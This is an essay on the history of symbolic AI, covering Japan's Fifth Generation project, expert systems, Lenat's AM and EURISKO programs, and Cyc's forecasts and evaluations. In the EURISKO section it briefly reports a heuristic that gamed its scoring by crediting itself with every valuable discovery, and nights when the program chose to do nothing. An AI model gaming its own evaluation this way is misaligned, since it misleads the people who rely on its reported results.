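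MITI had spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the project by 1992. Many histories give a figure of $850 million, which was an early estimate. ICOT built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, which roughly met the lower end of the speed target. It also wrote an operating system and a programming language for them, and experimental programs for designing circuits, comparing proteins and constructing legal arguments. One program settled several open questions in algebra. But ICOT did not produce a machine that could converse or translate well, and Japanese companies showed little interest in selling the computers. MITI offered the software free to anyone.

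Feigenbaum and McCorduck correctly predicted that the project would fall short of its full aims. They also expected its partial success to give Japan a hold on the market, the issue that mattered most to their readers, but it did not.

In June 1992, Fuchi told *The New York Times* that people had first called the project reckless and were now blaming it for missing its grand goals. He thought outsiders had exaggerated those goals from the beginning. His complaint was partly fair, since ICOT had concentrated on hardware and logic programming from early on, but Japan's own plans had included the translation and speech targets.

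### Hardware or knowledge?

Building special hardware was a mistake peculiar to projects of this type. Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that cheap workstations caught up with machines designed for logic, as they had with Lisp machines. ICOT's researchers recognized this and, in a follow-on project that ended in 1995, adapted their language to run on standard workstations.

ICOT's choice of programming language also caused trouble. Prolog, the best-known logic language, goes back and tries another rule if the first leads nowhere. ICOT left this feature out of its own language so that many processors could work together efficiently. The language was good for writing an operating system, but anyone who wanted to search a knowledge base had to program the search separately.

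Neither problem is much evidence for or against hand-written knowledge. The slow part of building MYCIN was the conversation between specialist and engineer, and a machine that drew inferences a thousand times faster would not have shortened it. ICOT spent most of its effort on the inference engine, although Feigenbaum had long held that knowledge mattered more. A separate Japanese project, EDR, spent about nine years compiling electronic dictionaries linked to some 400,000 concepts. The dictionaries were useful to researchers but did not give machines a general understanding of language.

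The Fifth Generation is weak evidence about whether an enormous hand-written knowledge base could work, because ICOT never built one. It is better evidence about how experts made their forecasts. Many in the West believed the approach was about to succeed because the project had a large budget and the support of the Japanese government and leading companies, even though nobody had yet shown how to collect the knowledge.

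J. Marshall Unger, an American linguist and early critic of the project, argued in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) that Japan was turning to AI largely because its writing system was so awkward for computers, and that AI would not solve this problem. He was right that the project would disappoint. But his explanation had little to do with cheap workstations or the labor of writing rules, so an observer could learn less about Cyc from it than from Chandrasekaran's remark.

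### The case for the defense

Defenders of expert systems reply that the technology, like the calculus programs of the 1960s, succeeded and then stopped being called AI. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from one of the fifty largest American companies said that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and only wanted to add another useful technique to the ones it had. Chandrasekaran said that a company might study a task to build an expert system, find that eighteen rules covered it, and write a simple program instead. He thought AI deserved some credit for that too.

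There is good evidence for this view. By the late 1990s, companies could buy software for XCON's task off the shelf. Datamation's *Configuring success* cites industry estimates of a $200 million market that would grow to $600 million in 2000. This market does not prove that the products descended from XCON, but the descent is clear in some business software. Charles Forgy, who designed the language XCON was written in, also invented a fast way to find which rules match the current facts. Widely used programs for applying business rules adopted his method, and banks and insurers still use such programs to check applications.

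The record of individual systems is more mixed. In 1995 the business researcher T. Grandon Gill followed up a large group of early commercial expert systems and found that only about a third were still in active use. Most of the others fell out of use because their developers left, their users never accepted them, or their companies changed priorities, rather than because they failed technically or economically. Gill's findings support the defenders' claim that the programs could do their jobs, but also show how much a rule base depended on the few people who understood it.

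None of this supports the larger hope that hand-written rules would lead to general intelligence. XCON's makers never claimed that it would, and a program that configures computers well is no more a step toward common sense than a good payroll program is. A prediction in 1984 that expert systems would be useful but remain narrow would have been right.

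## Cyc: plan, forecasts and results

Lenat wanted Cyc to supply expert systems with common sense, but he also hoped it would eventually learn by itself, which the makers of XCON had never promised of their program. He thought people would first have to spend years entering knowledge by hand, because two of his earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, had made discoveries for a while and then stopped.

### Two programs that ran out of ideas

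AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. One heuristic had AM try a less restrictive version of a concept if it had found very few examples of it. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by adding up the reasons for doing it, and always worked on the one with the highest score. It came upon the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

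After that, AM produced little but trivial arithmetic. Lenat estimated that each good discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If both estimates are right, the number of discoveries roughly equals the number of heuristics, so AM could make only a few hundred discoveries. It could invent concepts but not heuristics. Lenat revived it several times by adding heuristics himself, but the effect never lasted.

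He designed EURISKO to invent heuristics too. It became famous in 1981 by winning a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical round it lost 15 ships and destroyed five, so its opponents would run out first. It won again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules.

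Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO 40 percent. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted bad heuristics and added some of his own. EURISKO needed this supervision. One of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. On some nights EURISKO began to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Eventually it also stopped producing new ideas.

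Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck in this way because they know so much about everything else. A doctor who has run out of ideas about an infection can think of it as an invading army and wonder how to contain it. In their 1985 plan for Cyc, Lenat and colleagues wrote that learning programs, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge". They knew of no learning program that had started with a large body of knowledge.

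The evidence fitted other explanations about as well. AM had nothing to learn from except its own constructions, which it rated by rules that Lenat had written. AlphaZero also started with almost no knowledge, but it kept improving because every game had a definite result and it had vastly more computing power. EURISKO's greatest success came in a game where simulated battles showed which fleet was better. In a 1984 reply to critics, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another reason for AM's early success. AM represented mathematical functions as short Lisp programs, and a small change to such a program often produces another meaningful function. The same method didn't work for heuristics. Lenat never published the code of either program, so other researchers could not find out which explanation was right.

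### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

The first version of Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record about one concept, with labeled slots for its properties. The frame for coke, the fuel made from coal, had slots for color (gray), type (a solid fuel) and use (smelting). Each kind of slot also had its own frame, which could contain a method for working out a missing value.

Lenat and colleagues illustrated this with a medical rule: if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The rule has many exceptions, and the builders of an ordinary expert system would have to think of each one. With Cyc, the specialist only had to explain the terms in the rule, for instance by pointing out that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc could then find exceptions for itself:

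1. It looked in the frame for asking in an interview for a list of ways the action can fail, and found no list.
2. It looked up how to calculate such a list, and found that it should combine the ways in which each part of the action can fail.
3. It collected the parts from more general frames. Querying involves two-way communication and remembering.
4. These frames had no lists of failures either, but they did have preconditions. Communicating requires that the speaker wants to communicate and the listener can understand. Remembering requires an accurate memory.
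5. It took the opposite of each precondition as a possible failure.

This produced six exceptions. The patient might have misunderstood the question, remembered wrongly or not wanted to tell the truth. The doctor might have misunderstood the answer, misremembered what it meant or not really wanted to know. Cyc could discount the last, since doctors provide a service to patients.

None of the six came from a rule about medicine, so the example shows how general knowledge could reduce brittleness. But Lenat's team had written the few frames involved and knew they were the relevant ones. As Dreyfus later objected, the harder task was to find the relevant frames among millions.

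Frames were awkward for stating many ordinary facts, such as Austin being between Dallas and San Antonio, or one country believing that another wants something. By 1995 Lenat and his staff had replaced them with a richer form of logic. They had also abandoned certainty factors like MYCIN's, because the numbers became unmanageable when dozens of people made them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most statements as true by default, collects the arguments for and against a conclusion, and compares them. It also assigns statements to contexts. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except in total darkness or during heart surgery.

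A general statement can replace many particular ones. Cyc had an entry for each of about a thousand occupations, with facts such as "surgeons are doctors" and "masons are builders". It also had a rule that any two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a type of the other. From these Cyc could conclude that a surgeon is unlikely to be a mason, so nobody had to write separate statements for the roughly 500,000 possible pairs.

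Finding such conclusions quickly was difficult. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalled that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general theorem prover can in principle use any statement in the knowledge base, but it becomes very slow when there are millions. Lenat's staff therefore wrote fast special-purpose inference engines for common types of problem. Cyc had two engines in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. The staff eventually switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it. This programming is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge is all there is, although they could have replied that the engines needed no new theory of reasoning.

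### The plan

Cyc was too big for a university, so Lenat moved to Austin to join the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which American companies had founded because they feared Japan would take over the computer market. According to Stanford Magazine, its members included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, and they had plenty of money for long-term projects.

The 1985 plan was to work through a one-volume encyclopedia. A small group of researchers would first encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 less specialized staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying a similar article and changing the details. To describe Britannia metal, for instance, they could copy and edit the entry for pewter.

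The researchers also had to write down what each article left unsaid. The three-sentence entry on coke described it as a hard, gray fuel, left over when coal is heated without air, and used to extract metals from ore. To understand this, a reader needs to know much more, such as that breaking a piece of coke in half gives two pieces of coke, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. John McCarthy had suggested a harder example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To explain how Wellington knew, the team had to encode facts about the lives of famous people, the spread of news and the motives of people who pass it on. They ended up drawing a tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top.

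Around 1990, Cyc's main goal became encoding the knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves unstated, because Lenat had come to think Cyc needed it more than the text itself.

The plan had three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand, then Cyc would learn from reading and conversation, and finally it would do original research. Lenat compared the first stage to priming a pump, where people pour in some water by hand so that the pump can then draw up more by itself.

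The 1985 plan was unusually explicit about how the project could fail. At the time, encoding a new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts on average. The team expected this number to fall to about one concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles. If it didn't, they would need a different way to organize the knowledge. If they could not encode an example of every type of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

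But the plan assumed that AI had "for many years understood enough about representation and inference" for someone to sit down and do the work, and this soon proved wrong. Within about five years, Lenat's team had changed the language they stored knowledge in, how they handled uncertainty and much of their inference method. Lenat later counted about 150 technical obstacles and thought the team had dealt with all of them by 1990. That may be true, but some of the knowledge already entered had to be rewritten, and solving the obstacles took up much of the time the plan had allotted to entering knowledge.

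### Thirty years of forecasts

Lenat gave many dates for Cyc's progress, in technical papers at first and later mostly in interviews. The table gives the main ones.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff will have encoded most of a one-volume encyclopedia | 1993 | The team changed its goal |
| 1989 | Hardly anyone will consider having a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | Missed |
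| 1990 | Cyc will know enough to learn mostly by reading | About 1995 | Missed |
| 1991 | Cyc will have 10 million facts, and reading will be quicker than hand entry | 1994 or 1995 | Cyc reached 10 million by 2015 at the latest, but reading did not take over |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning, with Cyc's support | 2005 | Both fields advanced, almost entirely without Cyc |
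| 1997–1998 | A generally intelligent machine will exist | 2020 or 2025 | Cyc was not one; the systems that came closest learned from data |
| 2001 | Cyc will have 10 million statements, then 100 million, with the public's help | 2002, then 2007 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2001 | Cyc will have learned all that humanity knows, and will need experiments to learn more | About 2011 | Missed |

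Cyc's forecasts put learning by reading about ten years away in 1985, five years away in 1990 and up to ten years away in 1995. Repeated delays like these are a warning sign, though on their own they are weak evidence that an approach will fail.

Lenat's confidence also varied with the occasion. In the television documentary with Dreyfus, he put the chance of success at 60 percent. Later, in 1995, he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. The earlier figure is better evidence of what he expected, since people's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable, but in either case he was less certain than the dates suggest.

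Yuxi Liu published a long history of Cyc in 2025. According to the part of its abstract reprinted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work. Liu concluded that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

These totals are plausible. They imply a cost of $100,000 per person-year, which is reasonable for skilled staff, including overheads. Lenat's 1995 article gives 100 person-years for the first eleven years. The other 1,900 would then have required an average of about 70 people from 1995 to 2022, which fits a company whose staff numbered between about 50 and 200. Lenat also gave the figure of 30 million in the title of a 2022 memoir.

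Liu's description of the plan also matches the early papers, but Cyc's planners were not always confident. Their estimate of about 150 person-years covered only the staff who would copy and edit articles. It excluded the researchers' slower work on the first 400 articles and the underlying common sense.

### Sums an observer could have done

The estimate of 150 person-years assumed that one person could encode one paragraph a day. At that rate, a staff of 30 would have needed five years, the time the plan allowed. By the plan's own figures, encoding the encyclopedia was a sensible project for a medium-sized team, but it was doubtful that this would lead to a machine that could learn by itself.

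In 1991 Lenat put this take-off point at about 10 million facts and expected to reach it in 1994 or 1995. His team had reported about a million assertions in 1990, after roughly five years of work. Anyone who read both reports could have calculated at the time that the team would have to work about eleven times as fast to add nine million more in the next four years.

A better estimate became possible in November 1995, when Lenat reported that a person-century of effort had produced about a million hand-written axioms. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, a person-century is 200,000 hours, so each axiom took

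200,000 × 60 / 1,000,000 = 12 minutes.

This includes time spent on software and on redesigning the language, as well as typing. Lenat later gave a much higher figure of about 80 minutes per rule, which included drawing the knowledge out of people beforehand and testing and debugging the rule afterwards. The table shows how much work each rate implies.

| Statements | Person-years at 12 minutes each | Time for 50 people | Person-years at 80 minutes each | Time for 50 people |
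|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 2 years | 670 | 13 years |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 20 years | 6,700 | 130 years |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 200 years | 67,000 | 1,300 years |

The two rates are consistent because rules take longer to write than simple facts. Entering the fact that surgeons are doctors takes a few seconds. Writing a rule about what happens when something is cut in half takes much longer, since a lump of peanut butter becomes two lumps but a table does not become two tables. At 80 minutes each, a person-century is enough for only 150,000 rules. Most of the first million statements must therefore have been quicker to write, and the figures in the right-hand columns are too high for a knowledge base with a similar mix of facts and rules. They are a fair guide only if most of the missing common sense consists of rules. The 80-minute figure comes from Lenat's 2022 memoir,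 so it would not have helped an observer in the 1990s.

Even at the lower rate of effort per statement, the work required far more people than Lenat had. A person-century over eleven years is an average of about nine people. Nine people would have needed another hundred years to add the next nine million statements, and finishing in four years would have taken 225 people.

Lenat would have answered that he never expected the pace to stay the same. Copying and editing gets easier as the number of entries to copy from grows, and he thought Cyc would increasingly suggest new entries itself. The sums therefore show that the plan depended entirely on acceleration, though they don't prove it was impossible. An observer could look for signs of acceleration, and there was little sign of it by 1995. Lenat's team had counted about a million assertions in 1990, and the count was still about a million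 five years later.

The two counts may not be comparable, because the team rewrote much of the knowledge base in between. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring" and was trying to keep it low. In his occupations example, one well-chosen statement was worth half a million others. But the objection also applies to his own forecasts, which used such counts to predict when Cyc would take off.

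In 2001 Lenat planned to speed up work on Cyc by asking the public for help. Cyc then had about 1.5 million statements. Reaching 100 million by 2007, at 12 minutes per statement, would have required volunteers to do the work of about 1,600 full-time staff, which is about 65,000 people giving an hour a week. Hoping for that many volunteers was not absurd, since Wikipedia, which started the same year, attracted tens of thousands of regular contributors. But Wikipedia's volunteers wrote ordinary sentences, while a statement for Cyc had to be in the right logical form and the right context, a choice that could take even trained specialists several minutes. Cycorp, the company that had taken over Cyc from MCC, released part of the knowledge base to the public and later put out an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. Neither brought in anything like 100 million statements.

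### Past the take-off point

The strongest evidence against the plan is that Cyc reached the planned number of assertions and still did not begin learning mostly by reading. It passed 10 million assertions by 2015 at the latest, about twenty years behind schedule, and had more than 25 million in 2021 and about 30 million a year later. If the plan's only error had been in its arithmetic, Cyc would have switched to learning mostly by reading once it reached the planned size.

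In 2015, with about 15 million assertions entered in Cyc, Lenat said that the pump was 95 percent primed. A year later he told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was essentially done, and that most of the knowledge still to be added was specific to fields such as finance or cancer medicine (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016).

In 2023 he and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that games and language software had sped up the work of expanding Cyc, but that a person still checked every new axiom for accuracy, generality and the right context before it went in. Averaged over everything the company did, each assertion took about 8 minutes of work after 1995, compared with 12 before. That is an ordinary improvement for people with decades of practice, whereas the figure would have fallen close to zero if Cyc had begun to learn mostly by itself.

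The obstacle was translating English into logic. By about 2000 Cyc could do the reverse, turning its logical statements into stiff but correct English, which is a much easier task. In 2006 Cycorp's staff tested a system that searched for sentences and translated them into Cyc's language, and Cyc checked the results. Human reviewers judged about half of the output correct. At that error rate, people would have to check everything the system learned, so their time would still limit how fast it could learn.

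Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need varied widely, so a defender of the plan could say that 10 million was the wrong number. In 1995 Lenat recalled that he had originally hoped a million axioms would be enough. Around 1990 his team estimated that a million assertions were about 0.1 percent of common sense and that take-off would require 10 to 50 percent, which implies at least 100 million. The lack of a take-off at 30 million assertions doesn't rule out one at 100 million or a billion. But nobody explained how to calculate the threshold, and if it can always be raised, the theory makes no definite prediction. If the theory were right, learning should at least have become noticeably easier as Cyc grew, and there is little evidence that it did.

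Meanwhile, other researchers found that programs could learn to read without the million axioms. Lenat had argued in 1984 that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. In the original plan, Cyc's knowledge was supposed to make reading possible. But language models start with no facts and learn from text. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus were proposing that these models might help fill Cyc by translating English into logic.

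Lenat himself set out a fair test in 1995. He listed many uses for Cyc, including word processors that would catch mistakes in meaning and points the writer had promised to discuss but forgotten, computer-game characters with lives of their own, and better translation. He then asked whether people could get as far with something simpler than Cyc. "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically," he wrote. Language models now do most of the things on his list, at least fairly well. They are simpler than Cyc only in the sense that nobody had to write down what they know, but the question at issue was whether anybody had to.

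### The case for Cyc

Cyc's defenders can point out that Cycorp, unlike most expert-system companies of the 1980s, is still in business. According to Stanford Magazine, Cycorp separated from MCC in 1994 and has since earned its money from contracts with government and private companies for specialized uses of Cyc. About half its revenue came from the US government in the early 2000s, and from around 2016 it relied on commercial customers. Lenat said that it had always been profitable and never taken on debt.

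Some of the work seems to have made real use of Cyc's general knowledge. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cyc suggested possible interpretations, the doctor picked the right ones, and Cyc searched the clinic's database. In 2019 Lenat said that this project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions used in answering questions were already in it. If this is right, Cyc had partly solved a problem with ordinary expert systems, whose builders had to start again in every new field. But the figures are Lenat's own, and some former employees, writing anonymously online, suspected that clients could have obtained most of the same results from conventional software, and that programmers often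 wrote special code to get a project working.

Cycorp's survival is also weak evidence for the original hypothesis. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, Lenat described his company as "the last surviving large expert system company". Its survival was an achievement, but XCON had already shown that expert systems could be commercially useful.

A better argument for Cyc is that people can check its reasoning. When it selected patients for a study at the Cleveland Clinic, it was supposed to list the chain of facts and rules behind each choice, according to MIT Technology Review. A doctor who disagreed could find the faulty step, and an engineer could correct it. Language models can also generate explanations of their answers, but these may not describe how the model reached the answer.

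Lenat and Marcus built their 2023 paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, around this difference. They listed 16 abilities a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, making long chains of deductions and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. They thought language models were weak at many of these and Cyc was strong. They proposed combining the two, so that Cyc could check a language model's output and give it reliable facts to learn from.

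This is a sensible idea, and programs that check proofs already play a similar role in mathematics. But a valid proof can still give a wrong answer if it relies on a false rule, about surgery for example, or if the question was mistranslated into logic. Combined with a language model, Cyc would also have a much smaller role than Lenat had planned, since the language model would do the reading and supply most of the breadth of knowledge. This would resemble his 1995 guess that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks.

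Some defenders say Cyc should be judged as a piece of engineering, not as a failed experiment. The early papers partly support this. Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that Cyc was "not being built to demonstrate new AI theory". They called it a "beneficial juggernaut" that would attract users by its size and grow through their use. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha told reviewers that Cyc's most promising short-term uses were mundane, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases. By that standard Cyc did fairly well, although it never attracted the many outside users who were supposed to make it grow.

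But Lenat also made scientific claims for Cyc, so he can't fairly ask to be judged only on the spreadsheets. In their 1987 paper, he and Feigenbaum argued that researchers should build their hypotheses into programs and let the results prove them wrong, and they presented Cyc as a test of their own. The 1985 plan set milestones and consequences for missing them. In 2001 Lenat was still promising machines that would do original research.

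Lenat was right that a useful AI must somehow have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, but wrong about how a machine could get it. Wolfram, whose company had spent many years collecting computable knowledge, agreed wholeheartedly about the need for built-in knowledge. Many researchers in 1984 hoped that a clever enough method would make it unnecessary. Language models have vast and very general knowledge, much as Lenat's Breadth Hypothesis required.

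### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died in August 2023. In 2025 Cycorp was still selling Cyc to businesses as a system that could reason and explain itself. The company had withdrawn the free public version in 2017 and closed the research version about two years later. It had not published results for Cyc on the standard tests that other AI developers use, so outsiders could compare Cyc with language models only by looking at how customers used it. The known uses were mainly connecting databases, answering specialized questions and applying rules in particular fields. As of late 2026 there is no public evidence that Cyc has started to learn mainly by reading or has done original research.

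## What outsiders predicted about Cyc

Cyc's developers published little about what it could do, so most outsiders had to judge it from Lenat's writings, as Dreyfus did in 1992. Better evidence came from a computer scientist who asked Cyc everyday questions in 1994 and from a 2003 chemistry exam on which it was compared with two rivals. The fullest argument about Cyc's prospects took place on a blog in 2008, but the participants didn't rely on either test.

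### Six reviews and a visit

Lenat and R. V. Guha described Cyc's first five years in a book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. In 1993 a leading journal printed five reviews of it, and a sixth that also covered Ernest Davis's textbook on common sense (dblp, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61*, 1993). One of the five, *Book Review* (Elkan and Greiner, 1993), discussed how to check claims about Cyc's performance. This was a good question because Lenat mostly reported the number of assertions, which measures how much people had entered, not what the system could do with it.

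Another reviewer was Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel on the coming slump. He had once wanted to write common sense down in logic but gave up the idea in a 1987 article. He argued that unless a program's job is deduction, people can't write down facts for it without considering how it will use them, and that very little interesting reasoning is deduction. For instance, a doctor who guesses at a disease from its symptoms isn't deducing it. This was a serious objection to Cyc, whose staff put knowledge ahead of software. It also fits what happened later, since a language model learns facts and how to use them from the same text at the same time.

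In a long reply, Guha and Lenat defended Cyc as engineering. They saw content as the bottleneck in AI and changed the supporting software only when new content required it. This explained their priorities but didn't answer Elkan and Greiner's question, because engineers also have to test what they build. However, some of the reviewers' evidence was out of date, because by 1993 Cyc's team had replaced the frames described in the book with logical assertions.

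Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc in 1994 with a list of questions. The programmer Hal Finney later summarized Pratt's report in a mailing-list message titled *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001). The table shows the gaps Pratt described.

| Cyc knew that | Cyc did not know |
|---|---|
| Bread is a food | That bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | That hunger and starvation are related |
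| Some planets are larger than others | How large any of them is |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | That the sky is blue |

Pratt asked hardly any of his prepared questions because they were obviously too hard for Cyc. Finney concluded that nearly everything depended on whether someone had entered a particular fact. A few facts had useful rules attached, so that Cyc could infer "masculine" from "male", but it could draw no new conclusions from most facts.

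Gaps like these harm a reasoning program more than they harm a reference book. Suppose a knowledge base contains a random half of the everyday facts that people ask about. Someone who looks up single facts will find half of them, but a question that requires three facts together has only a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent chance of an answer. With 80 percent coverage, the chance rises to 51 percent. A program's abilities would therefore improve slowly at first and then quickly, which could have given Lenat some comfort. But he had expected Cyc to start learning mostly by reading at about this time, and a system that did not connect hunger with starvation was far from ready to do that.

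Finney was answering a defender of Cyc whom he called only Robin. Robin cited a Pentagon test from July 1998, in which Cyc and about a dozen other systems received 300 pages of data and had to answer complicated strategy questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Robin also thought Pratt should create more objective measures of progress if he wanted them. Finney replied that the Pentagon had not tested whether Cyc had common sense, but how well it combined facts that people had just given it, a task its staff had practiced for years. He considered it a bad sign that, as far as he knew, Cycorp had never invited Pratt or anyone else back to see the improvement.

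Pratt's visit was a small test, and Finney's account of it is secondhand. It is still better evidence than most, because it consists of particular questions and what Cyc knew about them. The visit showed that Lenat's dates were badly wrong, though not that the approach could never work. Finney estimated that the knowledge base had tripled by 2001, to 1.4 million assertions, but doubted that this would have changed Pratt's impression much.

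Outsiders had trouble establishing even how big Cyc was. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, put it at about 400,000 "significant" assertions in 1995, but Lenat reported a million that year. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, said Cyc had taken two person-centuries of work, twice Lenat's figure.

In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland called Cyc the severest test yet of the theory behind symbolic AI. He was disappointed by how it handled four old problems: what substances are, what causes are, how to reason from contradictory beliefs, and how to work out what an action leaves unchanged. But he also thought Cyc could fail and still leave the theory untested, because it might fail only from handling such problems badly, and someone else might handle them better.

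### The chemistry exam

Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could teach science and answer new questions about it. In October 2002 his company Vulcan started a pilot study called Project Halo. The three teams in it were Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by SRI International, a research institute in California.

Each team had four months to turn 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook into facts and rules. Vulcan then gave them 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted anything important. Vulcan's staff ran the programs on sealed machines. Three chemistry professors gave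 separate grades for the answers and the explanations.

Vulcan had made the exam hard to expose the technology's weaknesses, but all three systems did better than it expected. Most of the graders' marks for correct answers were above 40 percent, which corresponded to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the average student's 2.82. SRI came first overall, slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which was slightly ahead of Cycorp.

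| Team | General knowledge it started with | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Time to run the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | A library of general concepts | About 70% | 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | None | About 70% | 2 hours |
| Cycorp | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc | Just over 50% | More than 12 hours |

This result was good for hand-written rules but poor for Cyc. If broad knowledge helps a program cope with the unexpected, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had claimed, Cyc should have had an advantage over a system that started from nothing. The advantage should have been greatest on the 25 open-ended questions, which went a little beyond the textbook pages and sometimes needed common sense. SRI clearly won that part, and the organizers were surprised that Cycorp had not done better.

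Cycorp had some excuses. When Cyc could not prove any of the multiple-choice answers, it tried to rule out the wrong ones and sometimes gave more than one letter, which earned no credit. Its server crashed during the exam, and it ran out of time. Some of its explanations were more than 16 pages long and hid the chemistry among trivial steps, though the graders rarely found mistakes in them. Vulcan had also chosen this part of chemistry because it was fairly self-contained, so general knowledge mattered less. The exam is therefore weaker evidence that Cyc lacked common sense than that it did not make a new field easier to encode.

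All three systems failed badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution and whether the result was acceptable. (A pH below 7 is acidic, and one above 7 is alkaline.) The usual shortcut is to multiply the acid's constant by its concentration and take the square root, which gives the concentration of hydrogen ions:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

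This is a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid alkaline. A good student sees that this is absurd and remembers that water also contributes hydrogen ions. To do the same, a program would have had to examine its own method and work out why it had failed. None of the three could do this. McCarthy had complained about the same weakness in the expert systems of the 1980s.

The most useful result for forecasting the future of hand-coding was the cost. Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* and Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* both put it at about $10,000 per page. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, and a hundred of them would cost $1 billion. The resulting program would do about as well as an average student, as long as specialists translated every question for it. Vulcan did not conclude that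 the approach was wrong, and set out to lower the cost by building tools that would let scientists enter their knowledge without a knowledge engineer.

### The evaluation that nobody published

Tests like Halo were rare. In 2015 Davis and Marcus complained in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* that no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits had ever appeared. Outsiders could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with special subjects such as medical records. Neither critic was hostile to the idea behind Cyc. Davis had written a textbook that was reviewed together with Lenat's book in 1993, and Marcus was Lenat's co-author thirty years after that review. Davis suggested that Cyc's team could choose its own task and show that Cyc did well on it.

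Jarrold's *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology* described an internal Cyc Testing System, whose four kinds of tests gave Cyc's developers feedback as they worked. But outsiders could learn very little from a company's private tests. A firm with striking results usually has a reason to publish them, so Cycorp's silence was some evidence against Cyc, though weak, because Cycorp also had trade secrets and customers to protect.

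Not every informed outsider was disappointed. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose research group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus considered Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense, and thought it could still express a wider range of thoughts than the billion-fact databases common in industry. He had more experience with Cyc than most of its critics. But Lenat had promised that Cyc would be able to learn new thoughts, which is a different ability from expressing them.

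### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind within weeks. Their blog posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Cyc came up because the two disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky believed a few deep insights into a mind's design could make an enormous difference, while Hanson expected minds to improve as cities do, through many small changes.

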